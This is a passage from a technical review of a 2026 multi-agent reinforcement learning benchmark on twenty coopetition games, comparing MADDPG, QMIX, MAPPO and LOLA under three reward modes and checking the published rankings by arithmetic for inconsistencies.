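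## What did a 2026 study of all four on twenty mixed-motive games find?

Unlike the studies discussed so far, Pant and Yu's May 2026 study ran MADDPG, QMIX, MAPPO and LOLA on the same games. Pant and Yu designed the twenty games to model business relationships that management researchers call *coopetition*, in which firms cooperate to create value and compete over how to divide it.

### How the study worked

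Each of the four mechanism classes has five games, with two to six agents and 40 to 200 steps. In every game, an agent's action is a single number, which is how much of its budget for the step it contributes. Agents have no separate action for competing, so they can compete only by contributing less. MADDPG can output such a number directly, while QMIX has to choose from a list of fixed levels.

Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms, nine with centralised training and seven without, and they count LOLA among the seven. Runs lasted up to 1 million steps. The four algorithms played every game under three reward modes with seven seeds each, and Pant and Yu later added three or more seeds for some combinations. They used the settings from each algorithm's original paper where possible and kept them the same for all twenty games. The whole project took more than 25,000 training runs and cost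 about $10,500 in computing.

### One game from each class

The *hold-up game* belongs to the interdependence class. A supplier has bought equipment that is useful only for one buyer's orders, so the buyer can now push for a larger share of the profits. According to Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Reference*, the two agents can contribute up to 120 and 80 units per step, and the game ends early if the weaker partner leaves. The Coopetition-Gym documentation describes an agent's payoff as what it keeps, plus what it creates alone, plus its share of the joint value:

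πᵢ = (eᵢ − aᵢ) + 20 ln(1 + aᵢ) + αᵢ × joint value,

where eᵢ is the agent's budget, aᵢ its contribution and αᵢ its share. The first 20 units an agent contributes create a value of 61, but the next 20 add only 13. The joint value is usually 0.65 times the geometric mean of the contributions. If the two agents contribute 64 and 36, the geometric mean is 48 and the joint value is 31.2. If either contributes nothing, the joint value is zero.

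In the *trust dilemma*, two agents with 100 units each play a continuous version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each has a level of trust T in the other, between 0 and 1, which affects the payoffs and changes after every step:

T ← T + 0.10 × s⁺ × (1 − T) − 0.30 × s⁻ × T.

Here s⁺ and s⁻ measure how far the partner's contribution was above or below its usual level, on a scale from 0 to 1. If trust is at 0.9, one step with the worst possible signal lowers it to 0.63, and it takes 13 steps with the best possible signal to bring it back. According to the documentation, past violations also lower the highest level trust can reach.

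The *Apache game*, from the collective action class, models the volunteers who maintain the Apache web server. They share the project's output equally, but each pays for its own effort:

πᵢ = 25 × S^0.7 / n − aᵢ,

where S is the total contribution and n the number of agents. With five agents, each able to contribute up to 50 units, purely selfish agents would settle at about 13 units each and earn 80 per step. If all five contributed 50, each would earn about 189. An agent that has contributed a lot recently can also receive a loyalty bonus, which grows with its teammates' payoffs.

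The *App Store game*, from the reciprocity class, has three agents: Apple, a leading developer and a marginal one. Each of its 66 steps stands for a quarter of a year. An agent can receive a reciprocity bonus when a partner contributes more than its own recent average, and a penalty when the partner contributes less. Both are larger if the agent trusts the partner and depends on it heavily.

Four of the twenty games model real cases, and Pant and Yu scored these against the historical record. The Apache game got 52 points out of 60 and the App Store game 48 out of 55.

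### Three rewards from the same payoffs

With π for an agent's payoff and R for its learning signal, the three reward modes are:

- Private: Rᵢ = πᵢ
- Weighted: Rᵢ = πᵢ + Σ Dᵢⱼ πⱼ + Mᵢ, where the sum is over the other agents j
- Shared: Rᵢ = (π₁ + … + π_n) / n

The weight Dᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, measures how much agent i depends on agent j. Mᵢ is the trust, loyalty or reciprocity term, and it is zero in the interdependence games. In the other three classes, switching from private to weighted reward therefore adds both the other agents' payoffs and Mᵢ.

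In the hold-up game, the supplier's weight on the buyer's payoff is 0.85 and the buyer's weight on the supplier's payoff is 0.35. Suppose the buyer can exploit the supplier, raising its own payoff by 20 and lowering the supplier's by 40. The buyer's reward changes by +20 in the private mode, by 20 − 0.35 × 40 = +6 in the weighted mode, and by −10 in the shared mode. If the supplier could do the same to the buyer, its weighted reward would change by 20 − 0.85 × 40 = −14. The weighted reward therefore deters the supplier, who is the dependent partner, from exploiting the buyer, but it doesn't deter the powerful buyer from exploiting the supplier.

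Weighted returns are also larger because they count more payoffs. We can compare two algorithms' returns within one mode, but a rise in an algorithm's return from one mode to another doesn't show that its agents behaved better.

### How the four algorithms scored

The table gives returns under the weighted reward, averaged over ten seeds in most cases. For comparison, it includes agents that contribute at random, agents that play tit-for-tat, and ISAC (independent soft actor-critic), in which each agent learns alone from a replay buffer and gets an entropy bonus.

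| Algorithm | Interdependence | Trust | Collective action | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 68,427 | 57,191 | 607,784 | 118,428 |
| MADDPG | 47,595 | 44,069 | 152,480 | 93,894 |
| MAPPO | 37,480 | 28,990 | 89,460 | 62,120 |
| LOLA | 30,950 | 41,160 | 460,801 | 78,460 |
| ISAC | 65,364 | 65,496 | 1,272,300 | 122,285 |
| Tit-for-tat | 33,066 | 44,762 | 610,835 | 110,098 |
| Random | 17,595 | 32,418 | 56,780 | 42,680 |

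QMIX scored highest of the four in every class. This is surprising because QMIX needs a single team reward and the weighted mode gives each agent its own. The paper doesn't explain how the study combined them.

The order of the other three algorithms depends on the class of game. LOLA was last of the four in the interdependence games but second in the collective action games. MAPPO was last in every class except interdependence, and it did worse than random play in the trust games. The clearest reversal is between MAPPO and LOLA. MAPPO scored 21% more in the interdependence games, while LOLA scored 42% more in the trust games.

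MADDPG's ranking in the collective action games is harder to interpret. All its runs in the Apache game failed under the weighted reward, so its average can only cover the other four games. Returns are far larger in the Apache game, where ISAC, for example, earned about 5.5 million, compared with at most 425,000 in any of the other four.

None of the four algorithms was the best overall. ISAC beat QMIX in three of the four classes of game, and COMA, which has a central critic, beat it in all four. Tit-for-tat, which does not learn, beat MADDPG, MAPPO and LOLA in every class except interdependence, and slightly outperformed QMIX in collective action.

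MAPPO's central critic probably doesn't explain its low scores, because IPPO, which has a local critic, scored even lower in the three classes where the paper lists it. LOLA's scores in the first two classes were almost the same as those of a plain policy gradient (30,938 and 41,160), so anticipating the other agents' learning seems to have made little difference there.

An agent can do well in many of these games by finding a good contribution level and sticking to it. In the five collective action games, ISAC beat the best fixed level by only 0.6% to 1.3%. In a separate test of 20 algorithms on the interdependence and trust games, reported in the Coopetition-Gym documentation, agents that always contributed half their budget outscored every learning algorithm. A high return is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to respond to its partners.

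### Centralised training against independent learning

Pant and Yu also compared the best algorithm with centralised training to the best independent learner in each class, again under the weighted reward. A positive figure means the independent learner scored higher. The intervals come from a stratified bootstrap with 10,000 resamples.

| Class | Best with centralised training | Best independent learner | Independent learner's lead | 95% interval |
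|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | QMIX | ISAC | −4.8% | −6.7% to −2.8% |
| Trust | COMA | ISAC | +7.7% | +2.8% to +13.1% |
| Collective action | MASAC | ISAC | +11.8% | +6.6% to +19.4% |
| Reciprocity | COMA | ISAC | −2.9% | −6.8% to +1.5% |

Centralised training did better than independent learning in the interdependence games and worse in the trust and collective action games. The interval for the reciprocity games includes zero, so that result is unresolved, and Pant and Yu say that settling it would take more seeds. The direction of the difference was the same in all five interdependence games and in four of the five collective action games, but it varied more within the trust and reciprocity games.

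Pant and Yu suggest that centralised training does worse when the agents' actions change their relationship by building or damaging trust or loyalty. The central value estimate then keeps shifting during training, which shifts the agents' policies too, while an independent learner follows only its own reward. The relationship is fixed in the interdependence games, so this problem doesn't arise there.

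They offer this as an interpretation and didn't test it directly. One objection, raised by Lyu and colleagues, is that a local critic's estimates also shift as the other agents learn. Another is that ISAC differs from QMIX and COMA in much more than where its information comes from. The closest match to ISAC is MASAC, which is soft actor-critic with a central critic, and ISAC beat it in all four classes, including interdependence. But MAPPO, which is PPO with a central critic, beat IPPO in every class where the paper lists both. In these two pairs, whether a central critic helped depended on the learning algorithm, not on the class of game.

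### A different leader under a different reward

The reward mode changed which group came out ahead. In the App Store game, Pant and Yu again compared the best independent learner with the best algorithm trained centrally, using the seven original seeds:

| Reward mode | Independent learner's lead |
|---|---|
| Private | +8.1% |
| Weighted | −1.7% |
| Shared | −3.5% |

The leading group changed between private and weighted reward in 11 of the 20 games. In nine of those, as in the App Store game, independent learning led under the private reward and centralised training led under the weighted one. The comparison covers only the best algorithm in each group, so it doesn't show whether, for example, MADDPG and MAPPO would also swap places.

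Pant and Yu attribute the change to the other agents' payoffs entering the reward. They argue that if the size or variance of the rewards were the cause, the lead would shift steadily across the three modes, whereas it changed sign once and then stayed about the same. But the lead fell at each step, from 8.1% to −1.7% to −3.5%, so the figures don't rule out that cause. The reciprocity term M also enters the reward between the first and second modes, and may have contributed to the change. The paper gives no intervals for these gaps, so a lead of 1.7% could easily be due to chance.

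For each algorithm and game, Pant and Yu also calculated what share of the weighted return disappears under the private reward:

(weighted return − private return) / weighted return.

The median was 24% in the trust games and 60% in the collective action games. Part of this would occur even if neither agent changed its behaviour. If two agents have equal payoffs and each puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's, each agent's weighted reward is 1.5 times its own payoff, and the private mode removes a third of it.

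Twelve algorithms had medians between 34% and 53%, but MAPPO and three of its on-policy relatives had medians below 20%. Pant and Yu conclude that these four learned much the same policies whether or not the reward included their partners' payoffs. In the trust dilemma, MAPPO's figure was negative because it earned less under the weighted reward, even though that reward adds the partner's payoff to the agent's own. Pant and Yu take this as a sign that including the partner's payoff can make the learned policy worse.

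### MADDPG's unstable runs

MADDPG's results depended heavily on the seed in a game where a platform company deals with four developers. Some runs ended with returns of around 3,000 and others with 42,000 or more. Pant and Yu applied Hartigan's dip test to MADDPG's 16 runs and rejected the hypothesis that the returns came from a distribution with a single peak (p = 0.005). But the runs came from more than one reward mode, so differences in reward scale may have contributed to the split. For MADDPG, two of its variants and LOLA, returns on the added seeds were 59% to 93% lower than on the original seven.

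In the Apache game, the problem was worse. A run *diverges* when the numbers in its networks grow too large for the computer to represent and the results become undefined. MADDPG diverged on all 13 seeds under both the weighted and shared rewards, but on none under the private reward. Two variants of MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG, also diverged on every seed under the weighted and shared rewards. Under the private reward, MATD3 diverged on one seed and M3DDPG on three. A study that tested only the weighted or only the private reward would have made MADDPG look broken or reliable, depending on which reward it used.

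Pant and Yu attribute the problem to how methods with deterministic policies, such as MADDPG and its two variants, update their critics. The central critic alone can't be the cause, because MASAC, whose policies aren't deterministic, also has one and trained successfully on this game in all three modes. LOLA also trained successfully in all three.

Where MADDPG did train, it was still improving late in the run. Under the private reward, MADDPG and MATD3 reached returns of about 210,000 after 600,000 steps and about 643,000 after 1 million. Longer training might therefore have raised their scores considerably.

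Pant and Yu suspected three possible causes of the divergence: the link between agents' rewards, the larger size of the combined rewards, and a critic learning rate that was too high. They ran a follow-up on the Apache game with MADDPG and its two variants, testing each under all three reward modes and with critic learning rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. They used five seeds for each combination, for a total of 135 runs of 100,000 steps each.

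All 135 runs diverged at step 120. Lowering the learning rate didn't prevent this, and neither did using the private reward. Yet in the main study, which used the same five seeds, MADDPG had trained successfully on all of them under the private reward.

The paper's explanation is that the runs break down when the critic first learns from the replay buffer, which happened at step 120 in the follow-up and step 300 in the main study. It argues that the extra experience in the buffer by step 300 was enough to prevent the breakdown in most of the private runs but in none of the others. Elsewhere, the paper states that the reason the reward mode mattered in the main study hasn't been established, and that it could be how the rewards are linked, how much they vary or how large they are. The explanation could be tested by repeating the follow-up with learning delayed until step 300 and everything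 else unchanged. If it is right, most of the private runs should then succeed.

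## How far can the rankings in the 2026 twenty-game study be trusted?

The study's ranking of the four algorithms is unreliable. Pant and Yu ran all four on the same games, which makes their study the obvious place to look for a ranking, but checking their published numbers by arithmetic reveals several problems. Finding out what caused the problems would require the study's code.

### Did LOLA look ahead at all?

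In the trust games, LOLA has the same average return (41,160) and standard deviation (22,002) as REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient. In the interdependence games, LOLA averages 30,950 and REINFORCE 30,938, with standard deviations of 14,814 and 14,820. Each average covers about 50 training runs, so two methods that learned differently would almost never match this closely by chance.

The most likely explanation is that LOLA's shaping term was zero or nearly zero. This could happen if the assumed learning rate was tiny, or if the program failed to pass the gradient through the partner's predicted learning step. With the same seeds, LOLA would then learn just as REINFORCE does.

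Alternatively, both methods may have ended up at the same limit of the action range. According to Coopetition-Gym's *TrustDilemma-v0*, the next state in that game depends only on the current state and actions. Two policies that always contribute the same amount would therefore earn identical returns, however they were learned. The table may also contain a copying error.

The released training data could distinguish between these explanations. If the two methods' curves are identical from the first update, the look-ahead had no effect. If the curves differ at first and then meet, the action limit is the better explanation.

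Until someone checks whether opponent shaping affected LOLA's scores in the interdependence and trust games, those scores aren't evidence about opponent shaping. This includes the clearest reversal in the study, in which MAPPO beat LOLA in the interdependence games and lost to it in the trust games, because REINFORCE would have produced the same reversal in LOLA's place.

LOLA and REINFORCE do differ in the other classes. LOLA scored 3% higher in the reciprocity games and more than twice as high in the collective action games (460,801 against 198,620), but much of the gap in the collective action games must come from a single game.

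### One game decides the collective action ranking

ISAC's returns in the five collective action games were 5,539,736 in the Apache game and 424,560, 183,372, 124,120 and 90,548 in the others. Apache therefore supplies 87% of its total. MADDPG has no valid result in that game, so comparing the two published averages is misleading:

| Comparison | ISAC | MADDPG | MADDPG as a share of ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
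| Published averages | 1,272,300 | 152,480 | 12% |
| ISAC without Apache | 205,650 | 152,480 | 74% |

Even the 74% is doubtful, because MADDPG's published standard deviation of 285,630 doesn't fit an average over the other four games. Suppose every return lay between 0 and 425,000, which is about ISAC's average in the highest-paying of those games. With a mean of 152,480, the standard deviation could then be at most

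√(152,480 × (425,000 − 152,480)) ≈ 204,000.

One possible explanation is that MADDPG's average includes Apache after all, perhaps from the private-reward runs, which produced valid returns of about 210,000 to 643,000. Its true average over the other four games would then be below 152,480. The figures for MADDPG's two variants, MATD3 and M3DDPG, have the same problem.

Apache also makes it hard to rank the other algorithms. QMIX's total over the five games is 0.73 million higher than LOLA's, but that whole lead could come from Apache, and LOLA may even have done better than QMIX in the other four games.

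The Apache returns are also too large for the game as Pant and Yu describe it. If five agents all contribute the maximum of 50 units, their payoffs add up to about 943 per step. If each agent also counted every other agent's payoff in full and received the largest possible loyalty bonus, their rewards would add up to about 5,540 per step, or 333,000 over 60 steps. ISAC's reported return is more than 16 times that total.

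The study may have used more agents or a bonus that the paper leaves out. Pant and Yu put the number of agents in the game at five in some parts of the paper and six in others, while Coopetition-Gym's documentation lists 8 to 40. With 40 agents, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 7.7 million.

The reference levels for this class are also unreliable. ISAC beat the best fixed contribution in every individual game, but in the table of class averages, the best fixed contribution earned 1,295,480, which is 1.8% more than ISAC.

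Pant and Yu also regard ISAC's contributions, 35% to 45% of the budget, as more cooperative than selfish agents would choose. They put the selfish level in a team of four at 3.53 units out of 50. With their own constants, a selfish agent stops contributing when its share of the extra output equals the cost:

(25 × 0.7 × S^(−0.3)) / 4 = 1.

This gives a total contribution S of about 137, or 34 units per agent, which is 68% of the budget. ISAC's agents therefore contributed less than this selfish level in the four-agent games.

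### Why did PPO do worse than random play?

IPPO scored below random play in all three classes where the paper lists it, and MAPPO did in the trust games. A method that learns for up to a million steps should normally beat random choices, so there may be a problem with the set-up.

The scale of the actions is one possible explanation. In Coopetition-Gym's *Quick Start Tutorial*, agents in the trust dilemma contribute between 0 and 100 units, and anything up to 35 counts as defection. The study trained IPPO and ISAC through Stable-Baselines3, a code library. By default, that library's PPO draws its first actions from a bell curve centred near 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and moves any action outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. With these defaults, about half of the first contributions would be exactly 0, and nearly all the rest would be below 2.

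The library's version of soft actor-critic, the method behind ISAC, stretches its output over the whole range, so its actions start at around 50, which is also the average for random agents. Because methods differ in this scaling, the library's documentation advises users to rescale actions to between −1 and 1.

A low start is especially harmful in the trust dilemma, which ends early if average trust falls below 0.05. Trust starts at 0.5 and, at the paper's rates, falls by about 30% per step if neither agent contributes, so the game ends after seven steps instead of 100. The agents then get very little experience of the rewards cooperation could bring.

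The documentation partly supports this explanation. The recipe for IPPO in Coopetition-Gym's *Evaluation Protocol* passes the game to PPO without rescaling the actions, and trains for 100,000 steps in batches of 2,048, or about 49 batches. As a rough guide, PPO's clipping starts to take effect once the centre of the bell curve has moved by about 0.2. If each batch moved it that far, the centre would reach only about 10 by the end. A run of 1 million steps has 488 batches, enough at that rate to cover almost the whole range. A poor start could therefore slow IPPO down a lot, but it wouldn't necessarily make IPPO fail in the longer runs.

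Pant and Yu's experiment with a second action suggests the same thing. Besides contributing, each agent chose how much of the joint value to take for itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. IPPO ended at exactly 0 in most settings, but ISAC didn't. IPPO still collapsed in most runs when Pant and Yu tried four sizes of entropy bonus, so they concluded that the behaviour was structural. Clipped actions could also explain it. If the centre of the bell curve from which IPPO samples its actions drifts well below 0, nearly every action is clipped to 0, and the agent can no longer learn from the reward which way to move the centre. Rescaling the actions would test this, but Pant and Yu don't report trying it.

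Other results fit this explanation less well. IA2C, a simpler relative of IPPO, used the same library and still scored 245,515 in the collective action games, against 56,780 for random play. It may have improved faster from the low start because it normally updates far more often and doesn't limit the size of each update. MAPPO ran on the study's own training code, which may have handled actions differently.

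MAPPO scored between 2.0 and 2.8 times as much as IPPO in the three classes that list both, which is another sign that the set-up affected the results. Coopetition-Gym describes 19 of the 20 games as fully observable, which leaves MAPPO's central critic little extra information to use. The two algorithms should therefore be nearly the same here, as they were in Yu and colleagues' football tests. The difference in training code is a more likely cause of such a large gap than the central critic.

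The documentation also has a results table for the trust dilemma, in which MAPPO (162.8) and IPPO (145.2) both beat random play (82.4), the opposite of the paper's ranking. But the table can't show which ranking is right, because its figure for random play is inconsistent with the game's payoff formula. The table defines a return as the total for both agents over an episode. Under the formula, a single agent earns at least 92 in one step, even before any joint value is added, which is already more than the 82.4 reported for random play.

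The IPPO recipe loads a game that takes both agents' contributions as one list, so a single policy would choose for both of them. If the study trained ISAC this way, its best "independent" learner was a central controller. Pant and Yu describe ISAC as training each agent separately, so the problem may exist only in the documentation. It is still worth checking, because their comparison of independent and centralised training depends on ISAC.

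### Did QMIX face an easier problem?

Pant and Yu don't say how many contribution levels QMIX could choose from, or how they combined the agents' separate rewards for it. EPyMARL, a code library for multi-agent algorithms, supports QMIX, VDN and COMA only when all agents share a reward. It used to handle games with individual rewards by adding the rewards together.

If the study did the same, QMIX would learn not to exploit the supplier in the earlier example from the hold-up game. Exploiting the supplier raises the buyer's weighted reward by 6, so a selfish buyer would do it. But the supplier's weighted reward changes by −40 + 0.85 × 20 = −23, so the sum of the two rewards falls by 17.

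QMIX's first place among the four could then be due to the summed reward rather than its mixing network. If the study scored algorithms on the agents' total return, QMIX would also have trained directly on the quantity that decided the ranking, while MADDPG and MAPPO trained each agent on its own reward.

The same doubt applies to the comparison between centralised and independent training. In three of the four classes, the best centralised algorithm was QMIX or COMA, which both train on a team reward, so a lead for centralised training might be due to the team reward instead. A team reward wouldn't explain every result, though, since the independent algorithm ISAC beat COMA in the trust games.

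### Do the four classes isolate four mechanisms?

At least three of the five interdependence games seem to include changing trust, although Pant and Yu suggest that centralised training did well in these games because the relationship between the agents never changes. They describe trust as varying between phases of the alliance in the Renault–Nissan game. Coopetition-Gym rates the hold-up game's sensitivity to trust as "very high", and a third game ends when trust collapses.

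The classes also differ in the number of agents per game. Four of the five trust games have two agents, while every collective action game has at least four. If an algorithm does better in one class than in another, the number of agents could be the reason. To isolate the effect of trust, an experimenter would need to compare versions of the same game with and without it.

### Where the paper contradicts itself

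In the chapter on algorithms, Pant and Yu write that centralised training does better in the interdependence and collective action games, and that independent learning matches or beats it in the trust and reciprocity games. The results chapter and the published returns show the opposite for collective action and reciprocity.

The discussion of reward modes has a similar error. Its opening paragraph says centralised methods do better than independent learning under the private reward, but the table for the App Store game shows independent learning ahead by 8.1%.

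The size of each lead also depends on which part of the paper the averages come from. In the table below, a positive figure means the best independent learner was ahead.

| Class | Lead stated in the text | Lead from the table of best algorithms | Lead from the table of all algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | −4.8% | −5.9% | −6.1% |
| Trust | +7.7% | +7.5% | +11.8% |
| Collective action | +11.8% | +11.8% | +6.6% |
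| Reciprocity | −2.9% | −2.9% | −3.1% |

The leads are reassuringly consistent in direction, but those for trust and collective action change in size by about five percentage points, so the intervals printed beside them make them look more precise than they are. The paper also names QMIX as the best centralised algorithm in the interdependence games, although its full table puts COMA ahead, 69,613 to 68,427.

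Failed runs may also have affected the collective action result. Fourteen of MASAC's runs in this class ended with undefined returns under the weighted reward, and Pant and Yu left such runs out of the averages. Before failing, these runs had returns 5.3 times as high as those of the stable runs. Leaving them out may therefore have lowered the average for MASAC, the centralised algorithm that ISAC beat in this class. However, the failed runs may have had higher returns only because they were in games with larger payoffs.

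### The follow-up on MADDPG's failures

Pant and Yu draw different conclusions from their 135-run follow-up on MADDPG and its two variants. In one chapter, they rule out both the link between agents' rewards and the size of those rewards as the immediate cause of the breakdown, because the runs failed under the private reward too. In another, they leave both open as possible causes.

The second position is the sound one, because MADDPG's failures in the main study depended on the reward, and a failure that happens under every reward can't explain them.

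Another detail suggests that the follow-up may not have changed the reward at all. For each seed, the recorded return at step 60 was identical across all three algorithms, reward modes and learning rates. No learning had happened by then, so identical actions are expected. But the weighted reward also counts the other agents' payoffs, so its return should have differed.

The program may have recorded plain payoffs regardless of the reward mode. If it instead recorded the actual rewards, the reward setting had no effect, and the runs labelled "private" may have used another reward. That would also explain why those runs failed when the private runs in the main study didn't. Printing each agent's reward for a single step under each mode would show which explanation is right.

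### What is still worth using

Even if the study's rankings are wrong, its method of changing the reward while keeping the game fixed is valuable, because MADDPG's failures depend on the reward.

Pant and Yu's conclusion that MAPPO learned much the same policy under the private and weighted rewards needs correcting. They infer this because MAPPO typically lost less than 20% of its return under the private reward. But in the hold-up game, two agents with equal payoffs would lose 37.5% without changing their behaviour. If the weights in other games are similar, a loss below 20% suggests that MAPPO's agents behaved differently under the two rewards and earned lower payoffs under the weighted one.

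The idea that reward mode affects which group leads is best treated as a hypothesis. Pant and Yu found that the leader changed between reward modes in 11 of 20 games, but we would expect about ten changes if the two groups were equally good and chance decided every lead, so the 11 changes by themselves are no evidence of an effect.

Nine of the 11 changes favoured centralised training once the reward counted the other agents' payoffs. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 6.5% of the time. That suggests a pattern, but the games share code and payoff formulas, so they aren't 11 independent tests.

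No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by December 2026. In May, the project's results page, *Benchmark Results* (Pant and Yu, 2026), still described the results for all twenty games as forthcoming. Coopetition-Gym reported an earlier benchmark of ten of the games, but that benchmark comes from the same project, so it isn't an independent replication.

Pant and Yu checked reproducibility by training 267 combinations of algorithm, game and reward mode on two machines with the same seed, and the results matched exactly for every combination. This makes hardware faults or hidden randomness unlikely, but a mistake in the code would produce the same result on both machines.

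A replication could start with the trust dilemma, which has only two agents. It could run IPPO and MAPPO with and without rescaled actions to test the explanation for their low scores. It could also train QMIX on a summed reward, and MADDPG and MAPPO on both summed and individual rewards, to measure how much of QMIX's lead comes from the reward. Testing the change of leader would require all twenty games and new seeds, with a separate result for each game so that Apache alone can't determine which algorithm leads.
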